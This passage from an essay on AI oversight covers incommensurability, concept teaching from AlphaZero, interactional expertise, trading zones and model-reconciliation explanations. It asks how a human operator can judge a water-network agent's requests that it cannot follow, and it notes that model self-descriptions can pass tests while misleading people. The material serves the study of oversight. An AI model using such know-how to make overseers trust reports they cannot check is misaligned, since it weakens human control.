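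A second word for Copernican planets doesn't solve the Ptolemaic astronomer's problem either. Kuhn thinks that words for kinds of things obey a no-overlap principle, under which two kinds can share members only if one is a subtype of the other. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, for example. The Ptolemaic and Copernican sets of planets both include Mars, but neither set contains the other. Anyone who treated both as real kinds would have conflicting expectations about Mars, so the astronomer has to replace part of the old classification.

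Kuhn narrowed his claims over time. In 1962 he described whole scientific traditions as incommensurable, including their problems and standards. He later concentrated on small clusters of terms, and insisted that people can still compare incommensurable theories and choose between them rationally.

Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how physics students learn one such cluster, "force", "mass" and "weight". The teacher uses almost no definitions, and instead shows or describes varied situations and applies the words to them, often in sentences that are themselves laws of nature. From Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, students learn how bodies behave and, at the same time, part of what "mass" means.

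In a prerequisite graph, the whole cluster would have to be one item, so it would count as a single step even though it could take months.

Students also have to give up something they already believe. A child or an Aristotelian thinks that a force moves a thrown stone, while a falling stone moves freely. In Newtonian mechanics, forces act on both stones, and only a body moving in a straight line at constant speed is free of them. Kuhn still remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass, which had helped him unlearn the older idea.

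### Whether an untranslatable way of thinking makes sense

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argues that talk of radically different conceptual schemes is confused. He points out that Kuhn describes the science of earlier periods in modern English. If Kuhn can do this, the old science can't be so alien. Davidson also argues that people who speak of different points of view need a common system of coordinates on which to plot them, and that such a system would make the views comparable.

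Davidson argues mainly against the idea that translation could fail completely. Before we can treat someone's sounds as speech, we have to credit them with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly do that without translating what they say. If we can't translate any of it, we have little reason to think it is a language. An intermediary doesn't help. If a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, told us they were translating Plutonian, which we can't, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian word for "translating". The abstract of *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* concludes that if we succeed in interpreting someone, we don't need to speak of two schemes, and if we fail, we have no ground for doing so.

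Kuhn replies that understanding a language doesn't require translating it. He uses "translation" to mean a nearly mechanical procedure in which a manual supplies an equivalent for each string of words. He agrees that, with enough effort and imagination, a speaker of one language can learn to understand anything said in another. Someone who does this becomes bilingual but may still be unable to translate. French, for example, has several words for floor coverings, among them *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and none covers the same things as the English "mat". No single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where "the cat sat on the mat" is true, but a French speaker can easily learn to use "mat".

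This largely answers the point about Kuhn's modern English. When he writes about Ptolemy, he teaches his readers the older use of "planet" and then relies on it. But this position is weaker than talk of scientists living in different worlds might suggest. Davidson says Kuhn's scientists may be "only words apart", and Kuhn could agree and add that the words are hard to learn.

Davidson's argument gives an overseer reason to doubt an agent that says its reasoning is beyond all human language, because if nobody could interpret any of it, nobody would have grounds for calling it reasoning. Kuhn's account suggests that a longer message in the same words may not help the overseer understand at all. He also warns that a bilingual person must keep track of which community they are talking to. For example, an operator who has learned about pressure waves could still confuse a colleague by using "pressure"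 in the new sense.

### Why learners keep the old meaning

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey applied Kuhn's idea to children. She argued that young children may have one concept where adults have two, such as weight and density. An adult can say that steel is heavier than wood, meaning heavier for its size, and also that a log is heavier than a steel nail. A child who doesn't separate the two concepts can find these statements contradictory, and repeating them won't show the child the difference.

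Carey also defended Kuhn's claim that scientific languages can be untranslatable, using the example of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released. Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. A translator can match the two names, but the old one describes the gas by the absence of something that doesn't exist. Edward objects to Carey's defence in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*. Whether Carey or Edward is right, chemistry students can learn how Priestley used the term.

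The psychologist Michelene Chi explains many stubborn errors as mistakes about what kind of thing something is. Students often treat heat or electric current as a substance that objects contain, when it is a process. Students who think of current as a substance can easily conclude that a bulb uses it up, and they can keep that belief even after learning many correct facts about circuits. The operator who thinks of pressure as a level in a tank makes a similar mistake. In 2006, James Slotta and Chi reported that students who learned about processes as a category before studying electricity understood it better than students who did not. The agent might likewise do better to begin its explanation with a ripple crossing a pond than with the pressure log.

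In 2003, the education researchers Jan Meyer and Ray Land introduced the related idea of a threshold concept, one that changes how a student sees a whole subject. Opportunity cost in economics is a common example. Once students see the cost of a choice as the best alternative they gave up, many other decisions look different. Meyer and Land also describe threshold concepts as hard to unlearn and as connecting ideas that had seemed separate. The experience is familiar, but they hedge several of these features with words like "probably" and "potentially", so it is hard to test whether a given concept qualifies.

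The largest body of data comes from physics teaching. In 1998, Richard Hake compared test results from 62 introductory courses, which had 6,542 students in total. The tests covered motion and force in everyday situations, and the wrong answer choices reflected common beliefs. Hake measured each class's gain as a share of the improvement possible from its starting score. The 14 courses taught mainly by lecture averaged 0.23, and the 48 in which students worked on problems and got immediate feedback through discussion averaged 0.48. A class that started at 40% would finish at about 54% with the first gain and 69% with the second.

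These courses weren't a randomised sample, and keener teachers may have been more likely to adopt the newer methods and send in their results. Even so, after weeks of hearing Newton's laws, students in the lecture courses made less than a quarter of the possible improvement. Discussion may help because it shows which sense of "force" a student is using.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

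In these school subjects, the teacher already has the concept and a name for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people concepts that no human had named. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, learned by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers looked for concepts in its internal activity, the numbers that its neural network computes for each position.

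The researchers began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. From each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some inferior lines that it had considered. They then searched for a direction in the network's activity along which the preferred line scored higher than the inferior ones at every stage. Among the directions that worked, they chose one that used as little of the network as possible and treated it as a candidate concept.

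Many candidates would be familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so two filters followed.

- **Teachability.** The researchers collected further positions that fitted a candidate and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They tested this student on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
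- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct a candidate more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of those that remained.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. Most of the candidates in the 97.6% dropped out when no suitable student was available, so that figure isn't an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

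Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
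|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time.

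A grandmaster knows every element of this plan, including how to provoke a weakness and what a queen is worth, but combining them in this position is unfamiliar. The grandmaster improved from none out of four to two out of four on the concept behind this puzzle. Schut and colleagues say that they can't fully describe the concept in words. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. These players didn't yet trust the idea, even though they had thought of it.

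People can apparently learn some AI concepts from examples, without an explanation in words, but the evidence is thin. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Without any learning, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 11% of the time. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes with that split must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice the corrected standard error.

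Schut and colleagues do not describe a comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although they used this comparison for the AI students. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think elite players are less prone to it because they already look for unusual ideas. An ordinary overseer would probably learn less from the same examples, since the participants were four of the best players in the world and the concepts had passed a test of teachability.

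*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may represent familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

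### Whether Go professionals have learned from AI

Go provides evidence from many more players. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analyses professional games from 1980 to 2026. The paper's measure, strategic tension, is high when the fates of separate groups of stones depend strongly on one another. Professionals have played with more tension since AlphaGo beat a top player in 2016, which brings their play closer to that of strong programs.

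These data don't fully support the title's claim. The rise began around 2008, when weaker Go programs were improving, and there was no comparison group of professionals without AI. High tension alone isn't a sign of skill, because beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random play has even more. To distinguish skilled play from beginner and random play, Cerioli and colleagues also look at captures and the distance between moves. On those measures, modern professionals are close to the programs and away from beginners.

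Copying the programs' visible habits doesn't reproduce their play. Cerioli and colleagues built a simple player that imitated where a mixed group of programs tended to place stones but didn't look ahead. It produced unusually low tension, because the programs' high tension came from how their moves worked together. Human error rates rose steadily through the late middle of the game, while the programs' seemed to stay low, so professionals may have learned to enter complicated positions faster than they have learned to handle them.

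### New words for people and models to share

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose inventing words for concepts that have no name. They argue that people and models have different concepts, and that new words could let each refer to the other's. A useful word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise.

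"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" describes a method for adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training on examples adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. One word made this way controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes them more varied.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked models to describe in ordinary English what the words meant. To test a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions passed even though they seemed unrelated to the concept to a human reader. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms, and they show that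 a description can pass a test on the model and still mislead a person.

These experiments mainly show that people can teach a model a word for something they already understand and can name, such as flattery, length or incorrect answers. An overseer would need to learn new concepts from the model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a way to measure that learning. A model could teach a person a superhuman chess concept through conversation, examples and quizzes, and the person would then predict whether the concept applies to new positions.

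The same test could work for the water network. On a quiet day, the agent could invent a name for the dangerous pattern in its logs, show the operator some examples, and ask which of 20 new logs contain it. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so an operator who scored that well would very probably have learned something about how the agent uses the name.

But the operator would also have learned any mistakes in the agent's concept. If the agent wrongly applied the word to harmless ripples from a pump, an operator who had learned the concept well would do the same and be marked correct. To find out whether the concept is useful, someone would have to check it against which pipes later burst. The grandmasters' puzzles have the same limitation in principle, since agreement with AlphaZero counted as success, but AlphaZero's playing strength is good independent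 evidence that its ideas work.

### Mochizuki's proof and the problem of telling confusion from error

Sometimes nobody knows whether a hard argument contains a new concept or a mistake. The best-known recent case concerns the abc conjecture in number theory. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide them is usually larger than c. For 1,024 + 81 = 1,105, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 13 and 17, and their product is 6,630. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where the product is 6. According to the conjecture, if the product is raised to any fixed power greater than 1, even 1.001, only finitely many exceptions remain.

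In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a 500-page proof. Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word* describes how mathematicians were struggling with it about six months later. Mochizuki had created a new field, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, full of objects that other mathematicians had never heard of. Those who tried to read the proof got lost in details because they had no sense of its overall logic, and they might have dismissed it if he hadn't had such a strong record. He answered specific questions by email and wrote an overview, but many found the overview almost as hard to follow as the proof. Some leading figures reportedly had doubts that they wouldn't express in public.

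In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it had a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, and that small changes couldn't repair it. Very roughly, the theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and keeps them apart. Scholze and Stix treated matching copies as identical, and found that the crucial inequality then gave no information. Mochizuki replied that the theory depends on keeping the copies distinct, and that they had misunderstood it.

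More steps couldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the distinction had any content. Mochizuki saw it as a central idea of the theory, and Scholze and Stix thought it made no difference to the argument. The journal of Mochizuki's institute published the proof in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication didn't persuade most of the doubters. Kirti Joshi later claimed to have found another way past the disputed step, but Mochizuki and Scholze both rejected it. There was still no general agreement in 2025, when Mochizuki welcomed the idea of checking the theory in Lean.

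A successful check in Lean would settle the disputed step in Mochizuki's proof, provided that the formal definitions and the final statement were right. A failed attempt would settle much less, because his supporters could say that whoever wrote the formal version had misunderstood the concept. The Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate from the start, so specialists who struggled with its new construction had good reason to keep trying.

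An overseer who can't follow an agent is in the same position as Mochizuki's readers. The terms seem strange, a step doesn't appear to follow, and the agent replies that the overseer has misunderstood. This could happen whether the agent has a new concept or has made an error.

Suppose the operator thinks that 70% of the agent's unusual requests are sound. If the explanations would confuse them for 90% of the unsound requests and 60% of the sound ones, their confusion about this request lowers the probability that it is sound to about 61%. But if a sound request depends on a concept the operator lacks, its explanation might also confuse them 90% of the time. Their confusion is then no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 70%. Passing an independent check that approves 95% of sound requests and 20% of unsound ones would raise it to about 92%, even if the operator still didn't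 understand the explanation.

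## People and programs that can bridge part of the gap

An operator who can't tell whether the agent has a new idea or has made a mistake could ask someone who knows the field better. A hydraulic engineer would be ideal, but someone who has spent years talking with hydraulic engineers might be enough. Such people can follow and question specialists' arguments, even though they couldn't do the work themselves.

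### Fluency without practice

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language and judgments without the ability to practise it. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. Collins took the idea of interactional expertise partly from his years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments, but by the late 1990s he could discuss technical choices with them.

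Collins (2016) points out in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that each working physicist practises only one or two of the field's specialties and knows the others through conversation. Project managers and peer reviewers make technical decisions about work they have never done.

Collins and Evans (2015) go further in *Expertise Revisited I*. Their strong interactional hypothesis holds that someone with enough exposure to a field's talk could match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They offer it as a bold guess that may be wrong.

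They also describe an argument from 2000 that shows what this kind of fluency can do. Barry Barish directed LIGO, an American project that uses laser light to look for gravitational waves. LIGO was moving from a 40-metre prototype to detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish said the prototype's noise was already low enough, and that the hundredfold increase in length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of strengthening the light that the large detectors would need. It hadn't, so Collins asked whether the change could add noise that the prototype had never shown. "Of course," said Barish, but he called this technical noise, which sets no fundamental limit, though removing it takes hard work.

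Collins had found an assumption that Barish's argument depended on, and he could tell that renaming the noise didn't remove it. But he couldn't calculate how large the noise would be. His question was a good one even though LIGO went on to detect gravitational waves in 2015.

An overseer with similar fluency could notice that the agent at the valve has seen the wave double once and is predicting seven doublings. They could ask whether the forecast allows for friction, and object if the agent talked about the strength of the pipe instead. But they would still need someone else to recalculate the 14 minutes. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in a heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

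### Testing fluency with imitation games

In an imitation game, a judge sends typed questions to two hidden people. One belongs to a certain group and the other pretends to. If the judge can't tell them apart, the pretender has probably learned how the group talks.

Collins and Evans began with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You--Even When They're Wrong*, Collins says that colour-perceiving judges couldn't tell the colour-blind people from colour-perceivers. The researchers used perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison, as a contrast. Most people rarely hear anyone discuss what having it is like, so they should be bad at pretending to have it. In line with this reasoning, *Experiments with interactional expertise* by Collins, Evans and colleagues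 (2006) found overall that judges couldn't distinguish people immersed in a group's talk from its real members, but could pick out people who weren't immersed in it.

A later experiment compared blind people pretending to be sighted with sighted people pretending to be blind. The blind participants succeeded 86% of the time and the sighted participants 13%. Blind people hear sighted people talk every day, whereas most sighted people seldom talk with blind people.

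In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) point out that some participants in that experiment played more than one role, although the analysis treated their results as independent. Judges also wrote their own questions, so some pretenders may have faced harder ones. In the 2021 version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then judged the transcripts one at a time. This stricter design also produced evidence that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge through immersion.

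Collins also took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two chose him as the physicist. The rules helped him by excluding mathematical and personal questions, and so did editing that removed obvious signs of style.

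In 2015 he tried again with eight new questions and more people (Collins 2016, *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*). Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
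| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists again rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above astronomers who shared a department with some of them. The social scientists with no background gave everyone about the same mark. An overseer with no background could easily rate a sound explanation and a fluent bluff as equally good. Familiarity with Collins's work was enough to help the other social scientists see a difference.

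These tests show only that Collins could talk like a physicist. *Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, objects that one mathematical question would have exposed him, and that a gravitational-wave experimenter considered mathematics central to the job. The reviewer would also rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who can pass the test. This seems right when the referee has to check a calculation. But the marks in the table favour Collins, at least over the astronomers, when the referee has to judge which assumptions specialists would find suspicious.

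### How long fluency takes and how it fades

Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, but his intensive contact began in the mid-1990s. Within a few years he could hold technical conversations, and he passed the first test after nearly a decade of attending almost every conference. An overseer who needs only one part of a field might learn faster, but not in ten minutes. A water company would have to start long before the emergency, perhaps by having its operators sit in on the engineers' meetings.

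The fluency also has to be kept up to date. One question in the 2015 test asked why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind, and he marked the physicists' answers as wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. An overseer whose knowledge is out of date could reject a correct request just as confidently.

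Collins felt more strongly the loss of what he calls domain-specific discrimination, specialists' ability to judge how seriously to take one another. In the first two days after the 2015 signal appeared, he saved emails from 45 people and roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could look up a technical point, but learning whose doubts to take seriously would take years.

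Some critics want to define the idea more loosely, so that it covers anyone who can talk usefully with specialists. Collins and Evans fear this would let people claim expertise without demonstrating it. Another critic, the sociologist Rodrigo Ribeiro, has presented evidence that people who are closer to the practical work understand it better. Collins replies that they also hear more of the specialists' talk. Separating the two explanations would require people who have had plenty of exposure to the work but not the talk, or the reverse, and such people are rare.

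Collins learned from a community whose members had been discussing their work for decades, but no such community exists yet for a method that an AI agent invents itself. An overseer would have to learn the new concept directly, as the chess grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's concepts.

### Trading without agreement

The historian of science Peter Galison studied groups that cooperate without becoming fluent in each other's fields. He borrowed the idea of a trading zone from anthropologists, who had described how peoples with different languages and cultures exchange goods. The two sides can agree on the terms of a trade while disagreeing about what the goods are, or even what the exchange means.

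One of Galison's cases is the development of radar during the Second World War. Physicists described microwaves in a metal pipe with equations for electric and magnetic fields, while radio engineers thought in terms of circuits. The two groups came to share the "equivalent circuit", a simple diagram that replaced a complicated section of pipe with a few standard components that would have the same effect on a signal. Physicists could read the diagram as a summary of a field calculation, and engineers could use it as an extension of familiar radio practice, without solving the equations. Galison compares such shared languages to pidgins, the simplified languages that traders develop, some of which grow into full languages called creoles.

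In 2007 Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman sorted trading zones by whether the parties cooperate willingly and whether their cultures merge:

| | Cultures merge | Cultures stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Willing cooperation | Inter-language: a new common language grows, as in biochemistry | Fractionated: the parties share only some objects or some language, as in peer review |
| Coercion | Subversive: one culture displaces the other, as with global fast-food chains | Enforced: one side obeys without sharing the other's culture, like galley slaves |

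This corrects the trade metaphor's suggestion that partners have equal power. An operator who must approve requests on a form they had no say in designing could be closer to enforced trade than to the kind the radar engineers had. Interactional expertise belongs in the fractionated kind, where an interpreter learns another group's language without joining in its work. Collins and Evans also complain that writers often use "trading zone" as a label that makes a communication problem seem solved, without examining how the parties communicate.

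### What fixed categories leave out

An agent and its overseer could trade through a short form with agreed categories. For the valve, it might read:

- **Action:** close one valve slowly
- **Reversible:** yes
- **Worst harm if approved:** one district without water for an hour
- **Worst harm if refused:** the whole city without water for days
- **Answer needed within:** ten minutes

An operator could decide from this in a minute, without learning anything about waves. But they would have to trust the entries, and they might misunderstand a category without noticing. The agent may use "reversible" to mean that someone can reopen the valve, while the operator takes it to mean that nobody will suffer lasting harm, which would be false if the district has a dialysis clinic.

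The form also makes different requests look identical. Suppose 100 requests receive the same entries, and 90 of them are sound. However carefully the operator reads the form, they can't tell which 10 are unsound. If they approve all 100, 10 decisions are wrong, and if they refuse them all, 90 are wrong.

Adding a category to the form can help. Suppose the form also shows whether a forecast depends on a single sensor, and eight unsound requests and five sound ones rely on such forecasts. Refusing those 13 would reduce the wrong decisions from ten to seven. But someone has to realise that the category matters before adding it, so a form will probably work best for kinds of request that people have seen before.

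### Passing an explanation along a chain

Another approach is to put a chain of people or programs between the agent and the operator, so that neighbors in the chain share enough background to understand each other. The agent could explain the problem to a second AI system that writes for engineers. That system could brief a hydraulic engineer, who would tell the shift supervisor, who would tell the operator. Each step covers a shorter distance than the original gap, but each can also lose information.

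If every hop preserves 90% of what matters, 81% remains after two hops, about 73% after three and about 66% after four. On average, 4.6 of the seven items would then reach the operator. If the losses are independent, the chance that all seven arrive is about 5%.

The chain is still worthwhile if the agent could have conveyed only two items directly. But more hops aren't always better. If the engineer spoke to both the agent and the operator, there would be only two hops. Each would be longer, but if each preserved 80% of the information, 64% would reach the operator. That is almost as much as with the four-hop chain, and the shorter chain would probably be quicker.

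These figures assume that each intermediary loses different information. If all three had the same blind spot, 90% of the information could get through the whole chain, but the missing 10% might be the crucial part, and none of them would notice. This is a particular concern when the intermediaries are AIs built on the same model.

Intermediaries can add errors as well as lose information. The engineer's "14 minutes" might become "about a quarter of an hour" and then "15 to 20 minutes", and the operator would think there was time to spare. As a safeguard, the operator can repeat the request directly to the agent, which can then compare it with the original.

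Even a perfect intermediary can't pass on what the original speaker left out. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early gas laser whose circuit diagram didn't show where to mount a heavy capacitor. Scientists who worked from the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which required a long connecting wire, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They could do so without knowing why it helped.

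AI systems may be able to recover some of this knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer unspoken knowledge from experts' decisions and put it into words for novices. A program might study the water agent's past decisions in the same way, though its account could be persuasive without matching the agent's reasons. Specialists have already used AI models to help read AI proofs, but they knew enough to challenge the models' answers.

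### Whether language models have interactional expertise

A language model learns from what people say about an activity, usually without ever having practised it, so it seems like an ideal interactional expert. The evidence for this from imitation games is mixed.

Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, had rock climbers try to distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation but failed on questions about bodily experience. According to *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* by Segersven and Mannila, its jargon and facts were convincing, but its talk about fear and the discipline of training was not. Under the strong interactional hypothesis, a non-climber could learn to talk about fear by listening to climbers. Either the model had been trained on too little of that talk or the hypothesis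 is too strong. The study was a small pilot with a model that is now old.

A newer model did better on a broader test. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked 36 people in Finland to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from another participant in a test conducted in Finnish. The researchers expected the model to fail, partly because Finnish is scarce in training data and earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in Finland, had difficulty passing as majority Finns. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which is close to what guessing would produce. With only 36 verdicts, the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model. It also concerned ordinary life in Finland, so it doesn't show that the model could pass as a specialist.

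Collins and Thorne argue that specialists learn how to judge which papers to take seriously mainly by talking to one another in small groups, and that language models lack this knowledge because they have no access to those conversations. Collins had sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of building detectors. One praised its professional presentation, but they all chose to ignore it because they didn't know the author or the journal, the same few people kept citing each other, and it looked like a typical attack on relativity.

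Some of this evidence is written down, though. An AI agent could look up the author's record and the pattern of citations, even if it didn't know how much weight a physicist would give them. Collins and Thorne also accept that a model might one day learn by listening to specialists, as Collins did.

They also make a broader claim, which is harder to defend, that language models seem to grow cleverer mainly because people write down more of what they know, and that the intelligence therefore lies with the humans. But the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contained a code that no human had described. Models can evidently go beyond what people have written, even if they miss what specialists say only to each other.

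*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes a 2025 argument by Budding that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, under a definition based on how a system's internal structure produces its behaviour. Collins and Thorne instead ask whether the system belongs to a community, so a model could meet the standard Budding uses but fail theirs.

The second standard matters more for an AI go-between at the water company. Its training data may include every hydraulics textbook but not the fact that the night crew distrusts a certain sensor after heavy rain, because nobody has written this down. The company could ask its engineers to question the program about details like this before relying on it.

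Operators would judge this poorly if they went by how natural the program sounded. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on style, most often on colloquial language, were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

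## Finding the point where the overseer first disagrees

Go-betweens help to pass on a long explanation, but the agent may not need a long one, because it only has to supply the information that would change the operator's answer. People do this routinely, as when a doctor gives a patient fewer details than they would give a colleague.

It is hard for an agent to know what to leave out of an explanation. If it has a model of its overseer's beliefs, it can predict which corrections matter. It can also ask questions until it finds the earliest step in its reasoning that the overseer doesn't accept.

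### Correcting only what affects the plan

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a search for the fewest corrections to the listener's beliefs that would make a plan look right to the listener. They object that earlier planning programs justified each plan in terms of the program's own model, regardless of what the listener believed.

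A planning model consists of the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold beforehand, and effects. The best plan is the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. Model reconciliation uses the agent's own model, Mᴿ, and the agent's estimate of the human's model, Mᴴ. A plan needs explaining when it is the best one in Mᴿ but not in Mᴴ.

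- An explanation is a set of corrections to Mᴴ, each of which brings it closer to Mᴿ.
- An explanation is complete if the agent's plan is the best one in the corrected model.
- It is minimally complete if no complete explanation has fewer corrections.
- It is monotonic if the plan remains the best one whatever further corrections the human learns.

One example is a robot called Fetch, which may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before moving. To deliver a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem would leave out the tucking. Unlike the robot's model, the person's model doesn't include the facts that moving requires a tucked arm, that it requires a lowered body, and that tucking the arm also lowers the body. Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make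 the plan look right.

That explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they find out that moving also requires a lowered body, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, they will think the plan lacks a crouching step. The shortest monotonic explanation, meaning one that further learning can't invalidate, therefore includes both facts.

The search for a minimally complete explanation works like this:

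1. Start with Mᴴ.
2. Try each correction by itself, and check whether the agent's plan is now the best one.
3. If no single correction works, try pairs, then threes, and so on.
4. Stop at the first set that works. Every smaller set has already failed, so this one is as short as possible.

To save time, the program first tries corrections to actions that appear in its own plan or in the plan the human expects. For a monotonic explanation, it starts from Mᴿ and puts back as many of the human's mistakes as it can while keeping the plan optimal. The explanation then corrects the mistakes that the program couldn't put back.

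Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning puzzles. They made each human model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the robot's model. With ten deletions, the minimal explanations had two or three corrections in a block-stacking puzzle and one or two in a puzzle about planetary rovers. In a delivery puzzle with five deletions, they had four or five corrections, so they were little or no shorter than a list of every difference. The method helps only when most of the differences don't affect the plan.

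The search can also be slow. Ten differences allow 1,024 sets of corrections, and checking each set requires solving a new planning problem. On one of the harder block-stacking problems, the search took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, 600 seconds with seven and 6,850 seconds (nearly two hours) with ten. Computers have become faster since then, and *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) describes a different algorithm, based on logic solvers, but the number of possible sets still doubles with each added difference.

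Model reconciliation can also explain why no plan would work. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies it to systems that combine on–off decisions with continuous quantities, including one that monitors water levels. The method looks for a small set of requirements that conflict with one another. Suppose a tank holds 1 metre of water, a pump can add at most 0.1 metres a minute, and the level has to reach 3 metres within ten minutes. In that time the pump can raise it only to 2 metres. An operator can see from these four figures why no plan would work, without hearing about the other valves and pumps.

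### How people respond to minimal explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their mock rescue, a robot was inside a damaged building and its commander was outside with an out-of-date map. Rubble had since blocked some routes, and others had opened up.

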